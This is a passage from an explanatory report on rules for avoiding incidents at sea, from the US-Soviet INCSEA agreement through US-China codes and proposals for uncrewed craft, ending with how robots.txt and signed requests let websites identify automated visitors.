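John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under President Reagan, described the agreement's results at a news conference in 1983. He said that when the Americans saw a pattern of harassment, they raised it at the next review, "and those practices stopped". He also said that the Soviets had objected to the way American aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers approaching US exercises, and that the Americans had changed their procedures. The second example is more persuasive because a politician has less reason to invent a concession by his own side than a success.

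The attaché channel could also work during a crisis. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner west of Sakhalin Island on 1 September 1983, Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the attachés, as the agreement prescribed. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that he told the Soviets to "cut it out" and they did. At the 1984 review, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegation open about what had happened and very conciliatory.

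In the go-or-yield game, an agent that always goes can benefit from its stubbornness if nobody can penalise it later. The review let each navy penalise the other's stubbornness, if only by embarrassing it in front of fellow professionals or withholding a concession it wanted. The review had no judge and could impose no fines, so it worked only as long as each navy wanted something from the next meeting.

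### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

INCSEA did not cover territorial waters, and the two governments disagreed about who had a right to enter those waters in the Black Sea. The United States held that warships could cross another country's territorial sea in innocent passage without asking permission. Aceves (1993) describes an American programme to contest maritime claims that the United States considered excessive, including restrictions on innocent passage. The programme was informal at first, and President Carter made it more assertive in 1979.

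On 12 February 1988 the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The Soviet frigate *Bezzavetny* deliberately struck *Yorktown* to push it out to sea, and a smaller frigate, *SKR-6*, did the same to *Caron*. Both American ships continued, and *Yorktown* reported minor damage.

The collisions are poor evidence that INCSEA had failed, since its rules did not apply there. But they do show a limit of any traffic rule. The crews understood each other's intentions well enough. A better signal would not have helped, because the Soviet captains were trying to force the American ships out rather than pass them safely.

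The annual review still gave officers a place to discuss the dispute, although their agreement did not cover it and diplomats had to settle it. According to McKinney, a Soviet admiral complained at that summer's meeting that such voyages were "unnecessarily provocative". The American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the two governments issued a joint statement that ships of all kinds have the right of innocent passage. In return, by McKinney's account, the United States implicitly accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right so provocatively.

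### How far incidents fell

The most quoted figure is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo took it from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral, and does not say who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. Without those details, a figure from an article published 37 years after the signing is weak support for a precise 60% drop.

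Such counts also depend on what share of incidents crews report. If 100 incidents occurred in each of two years, and crews reported all of them in the first year but only 40 in the second, the count would fall even though behaviour had not changed. The agreement could equally have raised the count, because it gave crews a list of violations to report and officials a reason to collect the reports.

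There is better evidence that incidents declined. In 1985 Lehman said that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Winkler found that they fell steeply in number and severity, and Pedrozo, who opposed a similar agreement with China, accepts that this one worked. But all these accounts rest mainly on American testimony. McKinney criticises Winkler's book for using virtually no Russian sources, which leaves readers unable to tell whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault.

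During the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between the two navies and gives INCSEA part of the credit. The fleets were close together, so a lack of contact cannot explain the absence of serious incidents. But this was only one crisis, and both governments may have been watching their captains unusually closely.

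The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven more NATO members that signed their own versions of the agreement with Moscow, beginning with Britain in 1986. Raynova notes that these later versions include bans on dangerous lasers and on firing signal rockets towards ships, which the American agreement lacks.

### Procedure or détente

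The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called INCSEA "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 article. According to Lynn-Jones and Winkler, the agreement succeeded largely because naval officers dealt with each other directly and with little publicity, each side could repay good or bad conduct in kind, and neither had to give up a ship or a weapon.

Winkler particularly emphasizes the annual reviews and the use of naval attachés instead of diplomats. An admiral who hears that a destroyer crossed a carrier's bow at 300 yards knows what that means and can order captains to stop. A foreign ministry would have to ask the navy, and might hold back its answer to gain something in an unrelated dispute. Low publicity made it easier to concede a point, as the Americans did over their approach to Soviet bombers, without appearing to retreat. The agreement also avoided the problem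 of verification because it did not limit forces. A treaty that caps missiles requires each side to find out what the other is hiding, but both crews can see a dangerous manoeuvre.

The rival explanation is that détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the early 1970s, reduced friction between the navies and also produced the agreement. Détente does explain the timing. The United States had proposed talks in 1968, but the two sides first met in October 1971, the same week they announced Nixon's visit, and they finished days before the summit. INCSEA was one of nearly a dozen agreements signed there. The American role in the Vietnam War, which Winkler counts among the causes of the incidents, was also ending, which would have reduced friction even without an agreement.

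By Lehman's account, incidents in 1985 were still well below the level of the 1960s, although détente had collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan and some of the worst years of the late Cold War had followed. The reviews had also continued throughout. Harassment could still occur, as the *Harlan County* episode shows, but if détente had been the main cause of the decline, incidents should have returned to their old level. This favours the procedural explanation for the agreement's survival, even if détente was necessary to create it.

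The Soviet navy also had a motive that other rivals may lack. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, thought Soviet officers valued the agreement because it set their navy apart from the rest of the Soviet forces and let them deal directly with the US Navy. Pedrozo makes a similar point about prestige. If they were right, the Soviet navy was protecting its standing at home as well as its ships, which would help explain why it was so conciliatory in 1984.

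### Close passes since 2014, and the agreement since 2022

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, its aircraft again flew very close to American ships. In April 2016, two Su-24s repeatedly passed low over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. At the review that June, the Americans told the Russians that such behaviour was "just not helpful", in the words of Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy (Stars and Stripes, *Navy chief*, 2016). The low pass near USS *Porter* came eight months later. In November 2017, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea.

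This time the complaint did not stop the practice. One plausible reason is that the earlier harassment had often been a habit that Soviet admirals could easily end, while these flights may have been deliberate signals from the Russian government. An agreement meant to prevent accidents and restrain rash captains does much less to reduce a risk that a government has chosen to take.

The meetings continued, though Moss mentions gaps of several years. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) records one in Newport, Rhode Island, on 25 July 2017, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records another in Moscow on 25 July 2018.

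On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Navy was still treating the agreement as active. Its *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), an order to the fleet, warned that commanders were reporting too few violations and that this weakened the American position at the annual consultations. It reminded them to report violations within 15 days and to report any event they were unsure about. It added that an encounter could count as "safe and professional" under the Navy's other criteria and still violate INCSEA.

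Winkler, writing that spring, thought the war could justify withdrawing from such agreements, but argued that their negotiators had designed them for times like this, when one commander's mistake might look like an act of war. The fleet order is evidence of American intentions in the first weeks of the war, but it does not show whether the two navies met that year or how Russian commanders have treated the agreement since.

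## Naval codes with China and proposals for uncrewed craft

The United States and China developed their rules for naval encounters in stages, starting with a 1998 agreement to hold regular talks. In 2014 both joined a voluntary code for Pacific navies, and later that year their defence ministries signed a memorandum on safe conduct. All three are confidence-building measures, meaning agreed exchanges of information, rules of conduct or restraints that lower the risk of conflict starting by accident or misunderstanding.

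| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | The American and Chinese defence ministries | Yearly talks on what their ships and aircraft do |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), 2014 edition | 21 members of a Pacific naval forum | Voluntary safety procedures, signals and a list of conduct to avoid |
| Memorandum on air and maritime encounters, 2014, with a 2015 supplement | The American and Chinese defence ministries | Rules of behaviour for military ships and aircraft |

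### The 1998 agreement to hold talks

Pedrozo, who worked for the American side during the negotiations, describes the 1998 agreement as a way to promote common understandings between the two forces. The ministries would meet once a year, or more often if both wished. Some people wanted an agreement like INCSEA, but the US State and Defense Departments refused. The two sides therefore had a place to raise complaints, but they had not agreed on a list of conduct to avoid, as INCSEA's parties had.

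Two incidents in 2001 tested the talks. On 23 March a Chinese frigate ordered the American survey ship USNS *Bowditch* to leave an area of the Yellow Sea. On 1 April a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the damaged plane landed on the island, and China held the crew for eleven days. Delegates discussed the incidents at a special meeting in Guam that September and again in Beijing in December.

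The United States and China disagreed about whether the American craft should have been there. Both incidents took place in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a country controls fishing and other resources. China regards foreign military surveillance there as a hostile act, while the United States argues that the law of the sea permits it. The American and Soviet navies had avoided this problem because both wanted to keep watching each other. Pedrozo complains that Chinese delegates used the meetings to protest against American surveillance and arms sales to Taiwan.

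### Why China objected to the word "code"

*Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014) traces CUES to a 1994 proposal by New Zealand. The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum in which navy chiefs meet every two years, developed CUES. According to Pedrozo, the chiefs turned down an agreement modelled on INCSEA because INCSEA dealt with political tension between two countries, and they wanted professional cooperation among many navies.

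China was the only country to reject the code at the 2012 symposium. Ding Yiping, the deputy commander of the Chinese navy, said the word "code" suggested a legally binding agreement (Le Mière, 2014). Ding chaired the next symposium, in the Chinese city of Qingdao, where all 21 members voted for a new edition on 22 April 2014. The word stayed in the title, but a draft stated that the document was "not legally binding", according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*, a report by Reuters.

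Two crews that want to pass safely have a reason to follow the code even though it is not legally binding. But a government that wants to crowd a rival's ship can ignore the code without breaking a treaty.

CUES covers chance meetings between naval ships or aircraft. Crews should keep a safe speed and distance, stay away from ships in formation, and avoid simulated attacks, including with fire-control radar, which guides weapons to a target. An earlier edition, which Pedrozo describes, also discouraged aerobatics, harmful lasers and lights shone into a bridge or cockpit, and recommended radio as the quickest way to explain a manoeuvre. The 2014 draft tells crews when to fire green, yellow or red flares and gives them a list of English terms, so a Chinese officer who means to pass behind a Japanese ship can use a phrase that is in both crews' handbooks.

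The memorandum that the two defence ministries signed in November 2014 takes much of its guidance from CUES. Under it, commanders should avoid actions such as shining a light at the other ship's bridge or a laser at its personnel (Shugart, 2024, *Uncrewed but Confident*). Neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. The 2015 supplement covers encounters between aircraft.

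### Close passes despite the agreements

In December 2013, four months before the vote in Qingdao, a Chinese warship cut 100 yards in front of the cruiser USS *Cowpens*, according to American officials cited in Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014). At 15 knots, a ship covers 100 yards in about 12 seconds. *Cowpens* had to turn sharply to avoid a collision.

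Such passes continued after both countries accepted the new rules. In 2018 American and Chinese warships narrowly avoided a collision in the South China Sea, and in June 2023 a Chinese warship passed an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait in a way the United States called unsafe. In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Thomas Shugart counts these passes as violations of the collision regulations. Shugart, a retired submarine officer, adds that the existing agreement between the two countries should have ruled them out.

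The talks also became irregular. According to Shugart, China often rebuffed American efforts to restore military communication links, and senior military leaders from the two countries spoke in December 2023 for the first time in more than a year. Shugart thinks Chinese officials treat such links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour. By contrast, in 1980 the US Navy went to its annual review in Moscow because it had complaints to make. Contact with China had recovered somewhat by March 2026, when Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* described the US-China dialogue on maritime incidents as ongoing.

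Shugart also believes that China deliberately makes American operations near its coast seem more dangerous to discourage them. If so, clearer signals would not have prevented the close passes, just as they would not have prevented the Black Sea collisions of 1988. An agreement might still limit the damage. India and China's agreements to restrict military forces along their disputed border did not stop deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, but Shugart suggests that they kept deaths down, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms.

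A misunderstanding could also have worse consequences than in the 1970s. Shugart argues that a navy armed with missiles gains a large advantage by attacking first, and that Chinese military doctrine emphasises sudden attack. After a collision, each government might fear that the other was about to fire and might have little time to find out what had happened. Shugart acknowledges that wars have rarely started by accident.

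### Coast guards, fishing boats and disputed waters

Many of the ships that crowd one another off China do not belong to a navy. Pedrozo describes how the ships that harassed American survey and surveillance vessels changed over time:

| Period | Ships that usually challenged American vessels |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Warships of the Chinese navy |
| From 2002, after a new law on surveying | Patrol ships of the state ocean agency |
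| From 2006–2007, as China made new claims about resources and the environment | Fisheries patrol vessels |
| From 2009 | Cargo ships and fishing trawlers, alone or alongside government vessels |

In March 2009 two cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* was towing. When this failed, they stopped in front of the *Impeccable* and forced it to make an emergency stop. Three Chinese government vessels, including a naval intelligence ship, were also present. In May two fishing vessels came within 90 feet of USNS *Victorious*, whose unarmed crew drove them off with a water hose.

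CUES would not have covered the cargo ships or the trawlers. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* (Ton, 2017) makes the same criticism for the East and South China Seas as a whole, where most incidents involve civilian law enforcement. The collision regulations do apply to these ships, but those rules provide no yearly meeting where one government can press another about its fishing fleet. A government can use trawlers to harass a rival without breaking a naval code.

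It can also be hard to tell where CUES applies. Le Mière describes it as applying beyond territorial waters, while Ton finds its geographical scope unclear. In the South China Sea, several governments claim the same islands and the waters around them. Two crews may therefore disagree about whether they are in territorial waters and whether the code applies, and their ships' instruments cannot settle the territorial claim.

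### Pedrozo's case against a US–China INCSEA

In 2012, before the new edition of CUES and the memorandum, Pedrozo argued against an INCSEA-style agreement with China, partly on grounds of status. The Soviet navy had operated all over the world, whereas China had no aircraft carrier in service and 75 major surface warships to America's 102. Pedrozo feared that an agreement between equals would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and perhaps its budget, and that copying a Cold War treaty would define the two countries as adversaries. These arguments have aged badly, since twelve years later Shugart was concerned that the Chinese navy might win a battle by firing first.

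Pedrozo's legal objection has held up better. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their fleets free to go almost anywhere, but China wants to end American surveillance near its coast. Pedrozo expected Chinese negotiators to demand minimum distances, as the Soviets had, and then use them to push American ships and aircraft out of the zone.

Pedrozo also doubted that China would honor an agreement. For example, Chinese ships had carried out research in Japan's economic zone without giving the notice that a 2001 agreement required. Finally, he thought existing rules were sufficient. When the *Financial Times* asked Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, about the need for an agreement with China, he answered, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road."

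Admiral Timothy Keating recommended an agreement in 2007, before taking command of American forces in the Pacific. After the *Impeccable* incident, the retired admirals Eric McVadon and Sam Bateman and the academics Mark Valencia and Jon Van Dyke also supported one. According to Pedrozo, supporters argued that an agreement would prevent incidents and improve relations between the two militaries. Pedrozo agreed with McVadon that the two sides need ways to calm a confrontation, but thought they already had them.

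Two of Pedrozo's objections are in tension. If China ignores rules it has accepted, a new agreement may be useless, but so may the existing rules that Pedrozo preferred. The collision regulations also do not forbid a crew from aiming a missile launcher at another ship. CUES did discourage this, but in 2012 China had just refused to endorse it. The point about trawlers and coast guard ships is a reason to include them in an agreement, although China might have refused.

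Events since then partly support Pedrozo. Dangerous passes continued after the 2014 memorandum added many of the rules that advocates had wanted. The rules may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how many incidents would have occurred without them. But an agreement with China needs both good rules and the incentive that sustained the reviews with the Soviets, where each side wanted something from the next meeting.

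### The collision with an American drone

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper surveillance drone over the Black Sea. They flew close to it for nearly half an hour and dumped fuel over its wings and sensors, according to *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023). One fighter then clipped its propeller, and the American operators had to crash the drone into the sea. Russia later gave both pilots medals.

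According to Shugart, dumping fuel on the drone and flying in front of it would have violated INCSEA if it had had a crew. Shugart also doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented the collision, because a government can always break an agreement. The medals suggest that the Russian government approved of the pilots' conduct. But if INCSEA had covered drones, the US Navy could at least have raised the incident as a violation, which might have discouraged a repeat.

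The agreements with China have similar gaps. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* points out that the 2014 memorandum defines a military vessel by reference to Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea and a paragraph of CUES. Article 29 requires a warship to have a crew under military discipline, so an uncrewed navy boat does not seem to count.

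Even if the memorandum did cover uncrewed craft, many of its rules would not fit them. It protects people on the bridge from lights and lasers, but has no rule against blinding a boat's cameras or jamming its control link. An uncrewed craft may also be unable to answer a call on the usual radio frequencies. The rules for encounters between aircraft give little guidance on how two drones should avoid each other.

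### Proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

Two years before the drone collision, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) to address concerns about craft whose software makes its own decisions. A human captain can follow a broad order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard an instruction that no longer makes sense. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that the AI systems of the time could not do this, so commanders would have to fix a craft's responses before knowing what it would meet. AI systems have since become much better at following broad instructions, but a rival still cannot know how a particular system will interpret its orders.

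Their agreement would combine rules of conduct with advance information about deployments in disputed areas. Officers from both sides would be able to consult each other, perhaps through a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but the parties should write it down so that each knows what to expect.

Horowitz and Scharre cite prize law as a precedent. European states developed it mainly between the 15th and 19th centuries to regulate the capture of ships in wartime. Warships and privateers had to act largely on their own at sea. Prize law specified which ships they could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how captains had to provide for the safety of crews.

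Ideally, breaking such a rule would harm the side that broke it. For example, an army that kills soldiers who surrender gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. The collision rules partly work this way, because a captain who ignores them risks the ship and its crew. An uncrewed boat weakens that incentive. In the go-or-yield game, an agent that would lose only 2 in a collision, instead of 10, should go whenever the chance of the other yielding is above 1/2, rather than 5/6. A navy may take a risk with an uncrewed boat that no captain would take with a crew on board, though a collision would be just as bad for the people on the other ship.

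Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that a country could declare on its own that its autonomous craft will fire back if fired upon. If every country's craft fired only in response, none would fire first. The arrangement could still fail if a sensor registered a flare or an explosion as an attack, and both sides would then regard their own shots as return fire.

Kahn called for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in June 2023, three months after the MQ-9 drone collision, with more emphasis on what happens after an accident. When software is involved, a government may not know whether the other side ordered an attack, made a mistake or lost control. Kahn wants a protocol that helps governments exchange information, establish who is accountable and avoid an unwanted conflict. The collision was an early case of a confrontation in which only one side had lives at risk, though it was not an example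 of autonomous behaviour, because people directed the MQ-9 throughout.

### What a rival can check

Shugart's report for CNAS starts from the distrust between the United States and China. If either country cannot check whether the other is following a rule, it will suspect violations even when there are none. The report therefore separates facts that a rival can observe from those the rival mostly has to take on trust.

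| Fact about an uncrewed craft | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Yes, with its own sensors, provided it can detect the craft |
| Conduct in routine encounters | Yes, by comparing it with the agreed rules |
| Lights and markings | Yes, by eye |
| Information the craft broadcasts | Yes, by comparing it with radar and other sensors |
| Weapons on board | Sometimes, by eye |
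| Whether a person or software is in control | Not readily |
| When the craft will use force | Not readily |
| How its owner would react to losing it | Not readily, because intentions are hidden and can change |
| Which country owns it | Not readily, because several may have bought the same model |
| Whether a navy or a contractor operates it | Not readily |
| How many craft are in an area | Not readily, because many are small or hard to detect |
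| Whether it carries a nuclear weapon | Not readily |

Two navies that want to stop uncrewed boats from crowding their ships could agree that no such boat may come within a mile unless a person is steering it remotely. But a crew that saw an uncrewed boat half a mile away couldn't tell whether anyone was steering it, so they wouldn't know if it was breaking the rule. If the navies instead agreed that no uncrewed boat may come within a mile, the crew could check the distance on radar.

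CNAS therefore treats uncrewed craft as one group, whether they are autonomous or remotely controlled. The difference is in the software, so an observer cannot see it. According to Founders Pledge, the difference may also disappear in practice, because many remotely controlled craft are likely to switch to autonomous operation when they lose their control link.

A rival can check a boat's reported position against radar, and a two-mile discrepancy would show that the report is false. A light that means "under remote control" is harder to check, because a rival can see that the light is on but not whether anyone is at the controls. The same problem affects one of Shugart's proposals, a signal that a craft has "gone rogue" and its owner no longer controls it. The signal would warn nearby ships, but a navy could also use it to excuse a deliberate collision.

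Horowitz and Scharre point out that other countries can observe how an autonomous craft behaves even if they can't inspect its code. A long record of encounters without violations is therefore useful evidence. But the craft's owner could change the software the next day, and a craft that keeps its distance in peacetime may have different instructions for a crisis.

Shugart mentions that an adversary could also force an uncrewed craft to react in order to learn about its programming or the training of its remote operators. Each side would then have a reason to cause the dangerous encounters that the rules are meant to prevent, and to make its own craft harder to predict.

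Some of Shugart's recommendations rely on facts from the lower half of the table. The clearest case is a promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. A rival could not easily check this promise, though a government might still want to make it for its own safety. One expert told Shugart that the promise might also conflict with the American policy of not discussing which ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

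### From a declaration to a treaty

Shugart proposes three steps, each more ambitious than the last:

1. **A declaration.** The United States would announce that its uncrewed craft will follow CUES and the agreements with China. Allies and other countries in the region, such as Australia, Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines, could make similar announcements.
2. **Small amendments.** The United States and China would extend their existing agreements to uncrewed craft and wait for international bodies to update the traffic rules for sea and air.
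3. **A fuller agreement.** The two countries would set aside radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could communicate with uncrewed craft. They would promise not to blind navigation sensors or interfere with control links, and would ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. They could also define types of areas where uncrewed craft must be unarmed.

Either country could suspend any of the measures except the ban on nuclear weapons at any time. This makes the agreement easier to sign, because neither side has to give up an option it might need in a war. It also means either country could suspend the rules just as a crisis begins.

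China may resist measures that require inspection. According to Shugart, Chinese experts tend to think verification favors the stronger side, and want trust to come first. American negotiators usually hope verification will create trust. Rules about visible conduct partly avoid this disagreement, because a crew can check compliance from its own bridge.

### The tabletop exercise

CNAS tested these ideas in an exercise. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution designed it with Shugart and ran it. Founders Pledge, which helped fund the project, sent a participant and published an account. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft in the area. The organisers split the participants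 into groups, told each to assume that the two countries had adopted a different set of confidence-building measures before the crisis, and asked how events might unfold.

Shugart concluded that the measures might be ineffective once a full crisis begins. Either government might set the measures aside because uncrewed craft give it a way to apply pressure without killing anyone. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A country can show resolve by shooting down a drone, and the drone's owner can more easily decide not to retaliate than if a pilot had died. The destruction of the MQ-9 fits this pattern, since it did not lead to a battle. But a government that expects its rival to tolerate such losses may take more risks and misjudge which losses the rival will accept.

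Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports another conclusion from the exercise, that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses, or agrees and then cheats. Shugart argued that the United States would give up little by doing so because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would also put pressure on China, and predictable American craft would cause fewer accidents even if Chinese craft were reckless.

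This argument is reasonable for ordinary traffic, where both sides want to avoid a collision. A Chinese crew could plan around an American boat more easily if it knew what the boat would do. But the American side could predict Chinese craft no better than before. If American boats always gave way, a Chinese captain could also force them out of an area at no risk, so a declaration would need to state when a boat will hold its course.

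The exercise exposed weaknesses in the draft measures, according to the Founders Pledge participant. But it was a discussion among experts in Washington, so it cannot show how Chinese commanders would act in a real crisis or how often real software would break the rules.

### What governments have adopted

Governments have so far agreed more readily on general principles for military AI than on rules for encounters. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. Representatives of more than 50 countries met near Washington in March 2024 to discuss how to put it into practice, and by 2026, 60 countries had endorsed it. The declaration does not specify which way a drone should turn when it meets a rival's ship. In his March 2026 article, Horowitz still described an Autonomous Incidents Agreement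 as something countries could create.

Civilian rules have moved further, but more slowly than expected. In the 2024 CNAS report, Shugart anticipated a voluntary international code for autonomous ships (the MASS Code) in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028. Those dates are now 2026 and 2032, and the code does not cover warships.

Warships are already meeting uncrewed boats that these rules only partly cover. TWZ's *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* (2026) describes a meeting near the Philippines between a Chinese guided-missile destroyer and a Lightfish, a small uncrewed boat crossing the Pacific. The boat belonged to Seasats, a California company, so the collision regulations applied to it but the naval codes did not. The destroyer's crew could observe the boat's course and speed, but they would have found it much harder to tell whether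 it was working for the US Navy, which has hired similar boats in the Persian Gulf from another company, Saildrone.

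## Robots.txt and the identification of automated visitors to websites

Website operators, like the destroyer's crew, can often see what a visiting program does but not who is behind it. According to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was not human. The oldest convention for automated visitors is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone.

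### How robots.txt works

In 1994, crawlers were overwhelming Martijn Koster's website. (A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and collects what it finds.) Koster came up with the file, other webmasters contributed ideas, and search engines adopted it. *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* describes it as a de facto standard for over 20 years. The formal version came in September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9309. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, specify how a crawler should read a file such as this one:

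```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/public/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A crawler first looks for a group of rules under its own name. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, has its own group here, with a single rule that covers the whole site. A crawler with no group of its own follows the group marked with an asterisk. Under those rules, it may not fetch /drafts/plan.html. It may fetch /drafts/public/report.html, because two rules match that page and the longer one, which allows access, takes precedence. It may also fetch any page that no rule covers.

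A crawler with its own group in robots.txt ignores the general group, which can surprise site owners. If the general group ruled out /drafts/ but GPTBot's group ruled out only /images/, GPTBot would be allowed to read the drafts.

A crawler may fetch everything on a site that has no robots.txt file. If a server fault makes the file unavailable, the crawler must assume a complete ban, much as a ship's crew in doubt must assume a risk of collision. Crawlers should not rely on a saved copy for more than 24 hours, so a new rule may take a day to reach them.

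The standard uses "must" for many of these steps but sets no penalty for crawlers that skip them. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". Unless the owner has set up another barrier, the server will deliver a forbidden page to any program that requests it. The file is also public, so a hostile program can use it to find the pages the owner wanted left alone. Ignoring the file may still have legal consequences, according to research reviewed in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025).

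Captains have a reason to follow the collision regulations because breaking them puts their own ships at risk. A crawler that ignores robots.txt still gets the pages, so its operator has a reason to comply only if it cares about its reputation or fears that sites will block its crawler later.

### How well crawlers comply

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how bots responded to three kinds of rule, the mildest being a request to slow down and the strictest a ban on the whole site. To score compliance with the ban, the researchers divided a bot's requests for robots.txt by its total requests. A bot that obeyed the ban would request only robots.txt and score 1. A bot that requested the file 5 times and other pages 15 times would score 0.25.

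Bots complied less with stricter rules. Search engine optimisation crawlers, which gather data to help sites rank higher in search results, complied most. AI assistants and AI search crawlers did almost as well, which surprised the researchers because press and industry articles had accused AI bots of ignoring robots.txt. Individual bots differed so much that a category's average is a poor predictor of how any one bot will behave.

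*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites an earlier finding that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, obeyed robots.txt rules as written. But *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites research that found only "moderate compliance" by AI bots, with some of the breaches caused by spoofing.

Spoofing is a problem for any study that identifies bots by the names they send. A scraper that sends the name of an ordinary browser may not be counted as a bot, while one that sends GPTBot's name makes OpenAI look worse. So such studies are better evidence about companies that name their crawlers openly than about automated visitors in general.

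The weaker compliance with strict rules would be expected if crawler operators act in their own interest. An operator loses very little by slowing a crawler down, but obeying a complete ban means giving up the whole site.

### When the visitor sends no readers

Search engines and site owners both gained from the original arrangement. Suppose a search crawler fetches 1,000 pages, which costs the site 10 cents in server time, and the search engine then sends 100 readers, each worth 2 cents in advertising. The site gains $1.90. Now suppose an AI assistant fetches the same pages but answers its users' questions directly, so that only one reader visits the site. The site loses 8 cents. These numbers are invented, but an owner facing a similar difference might welcome the first crawler and ban the second, even if both behave identically on the site.

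A shopping agent may still bring an online shop a sale, but the shop can lose advertising. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that tens of billions of dollars of Amazon's advertising revenue could be at risk, since targeted advertising doesn't work if no person is looking at the page.

Website owners have responded by restricting more AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports an audit of the sites behind widely used training datasets, which found that restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024 and that OpenAI's crawlers were restricted most often. Another study found that restrictions later grew more slowly, and that a small but rising number of sites explicitly invite AI crawlers.

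AI companies use separate names for crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that supply AI search engines, and programs that fetch a page because a user has just asked about it. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon, which had already blocked GPTBot, added a rule in November 2025 against ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages for users. ChatGPT-User is a borderline case for a rule about crawlers, because fetching one page for one person is much more like browsing than crawling.

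*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* reports that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in its sample had only general rules for all crawlers. Cloudflare has introduced an extra line for robots.txt in which an owner can state separate preferences for search, AI training and AI input (the use of a page to answer a question). Like the rest of the file, this line depends on the visitor's cooperation.

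### Signing a request

A site must be able to identify its visitors to treat them differently. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* why the usual methods are inadequate. Any program can give another program's name as its own. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on servers rented from cloud companies, so an address may not show who is using it. An agent could set up a secret password with each site, but this is impractical for an agent that visits thousands.

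Their alternative, known as Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address that it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign a short text. This includes the name of the site it is visiting, the times at which the signature was created and will expire, and a code for the key. The agent normally sends the web address of the public key too.
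3. The site fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The site uses the public key to check that the signature fits the request, and it checks that the signature has not expired.
5. The site decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or block it.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their August 2026 text is a draft for discussion in an IETF working group, not yet a standard.

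### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender held a key published at a particular web address. Because the address stays the same, the site can recognise the visitor next time even if the operator has changed its keys.

The signature does not prove who runs the agent, that the agent is harmless or that it has permission to do what it asks. A fraudster could register an address one letter different from a well-known shopping service's, and the fraudster's agent could then sign every request correctly and pass every signature check.

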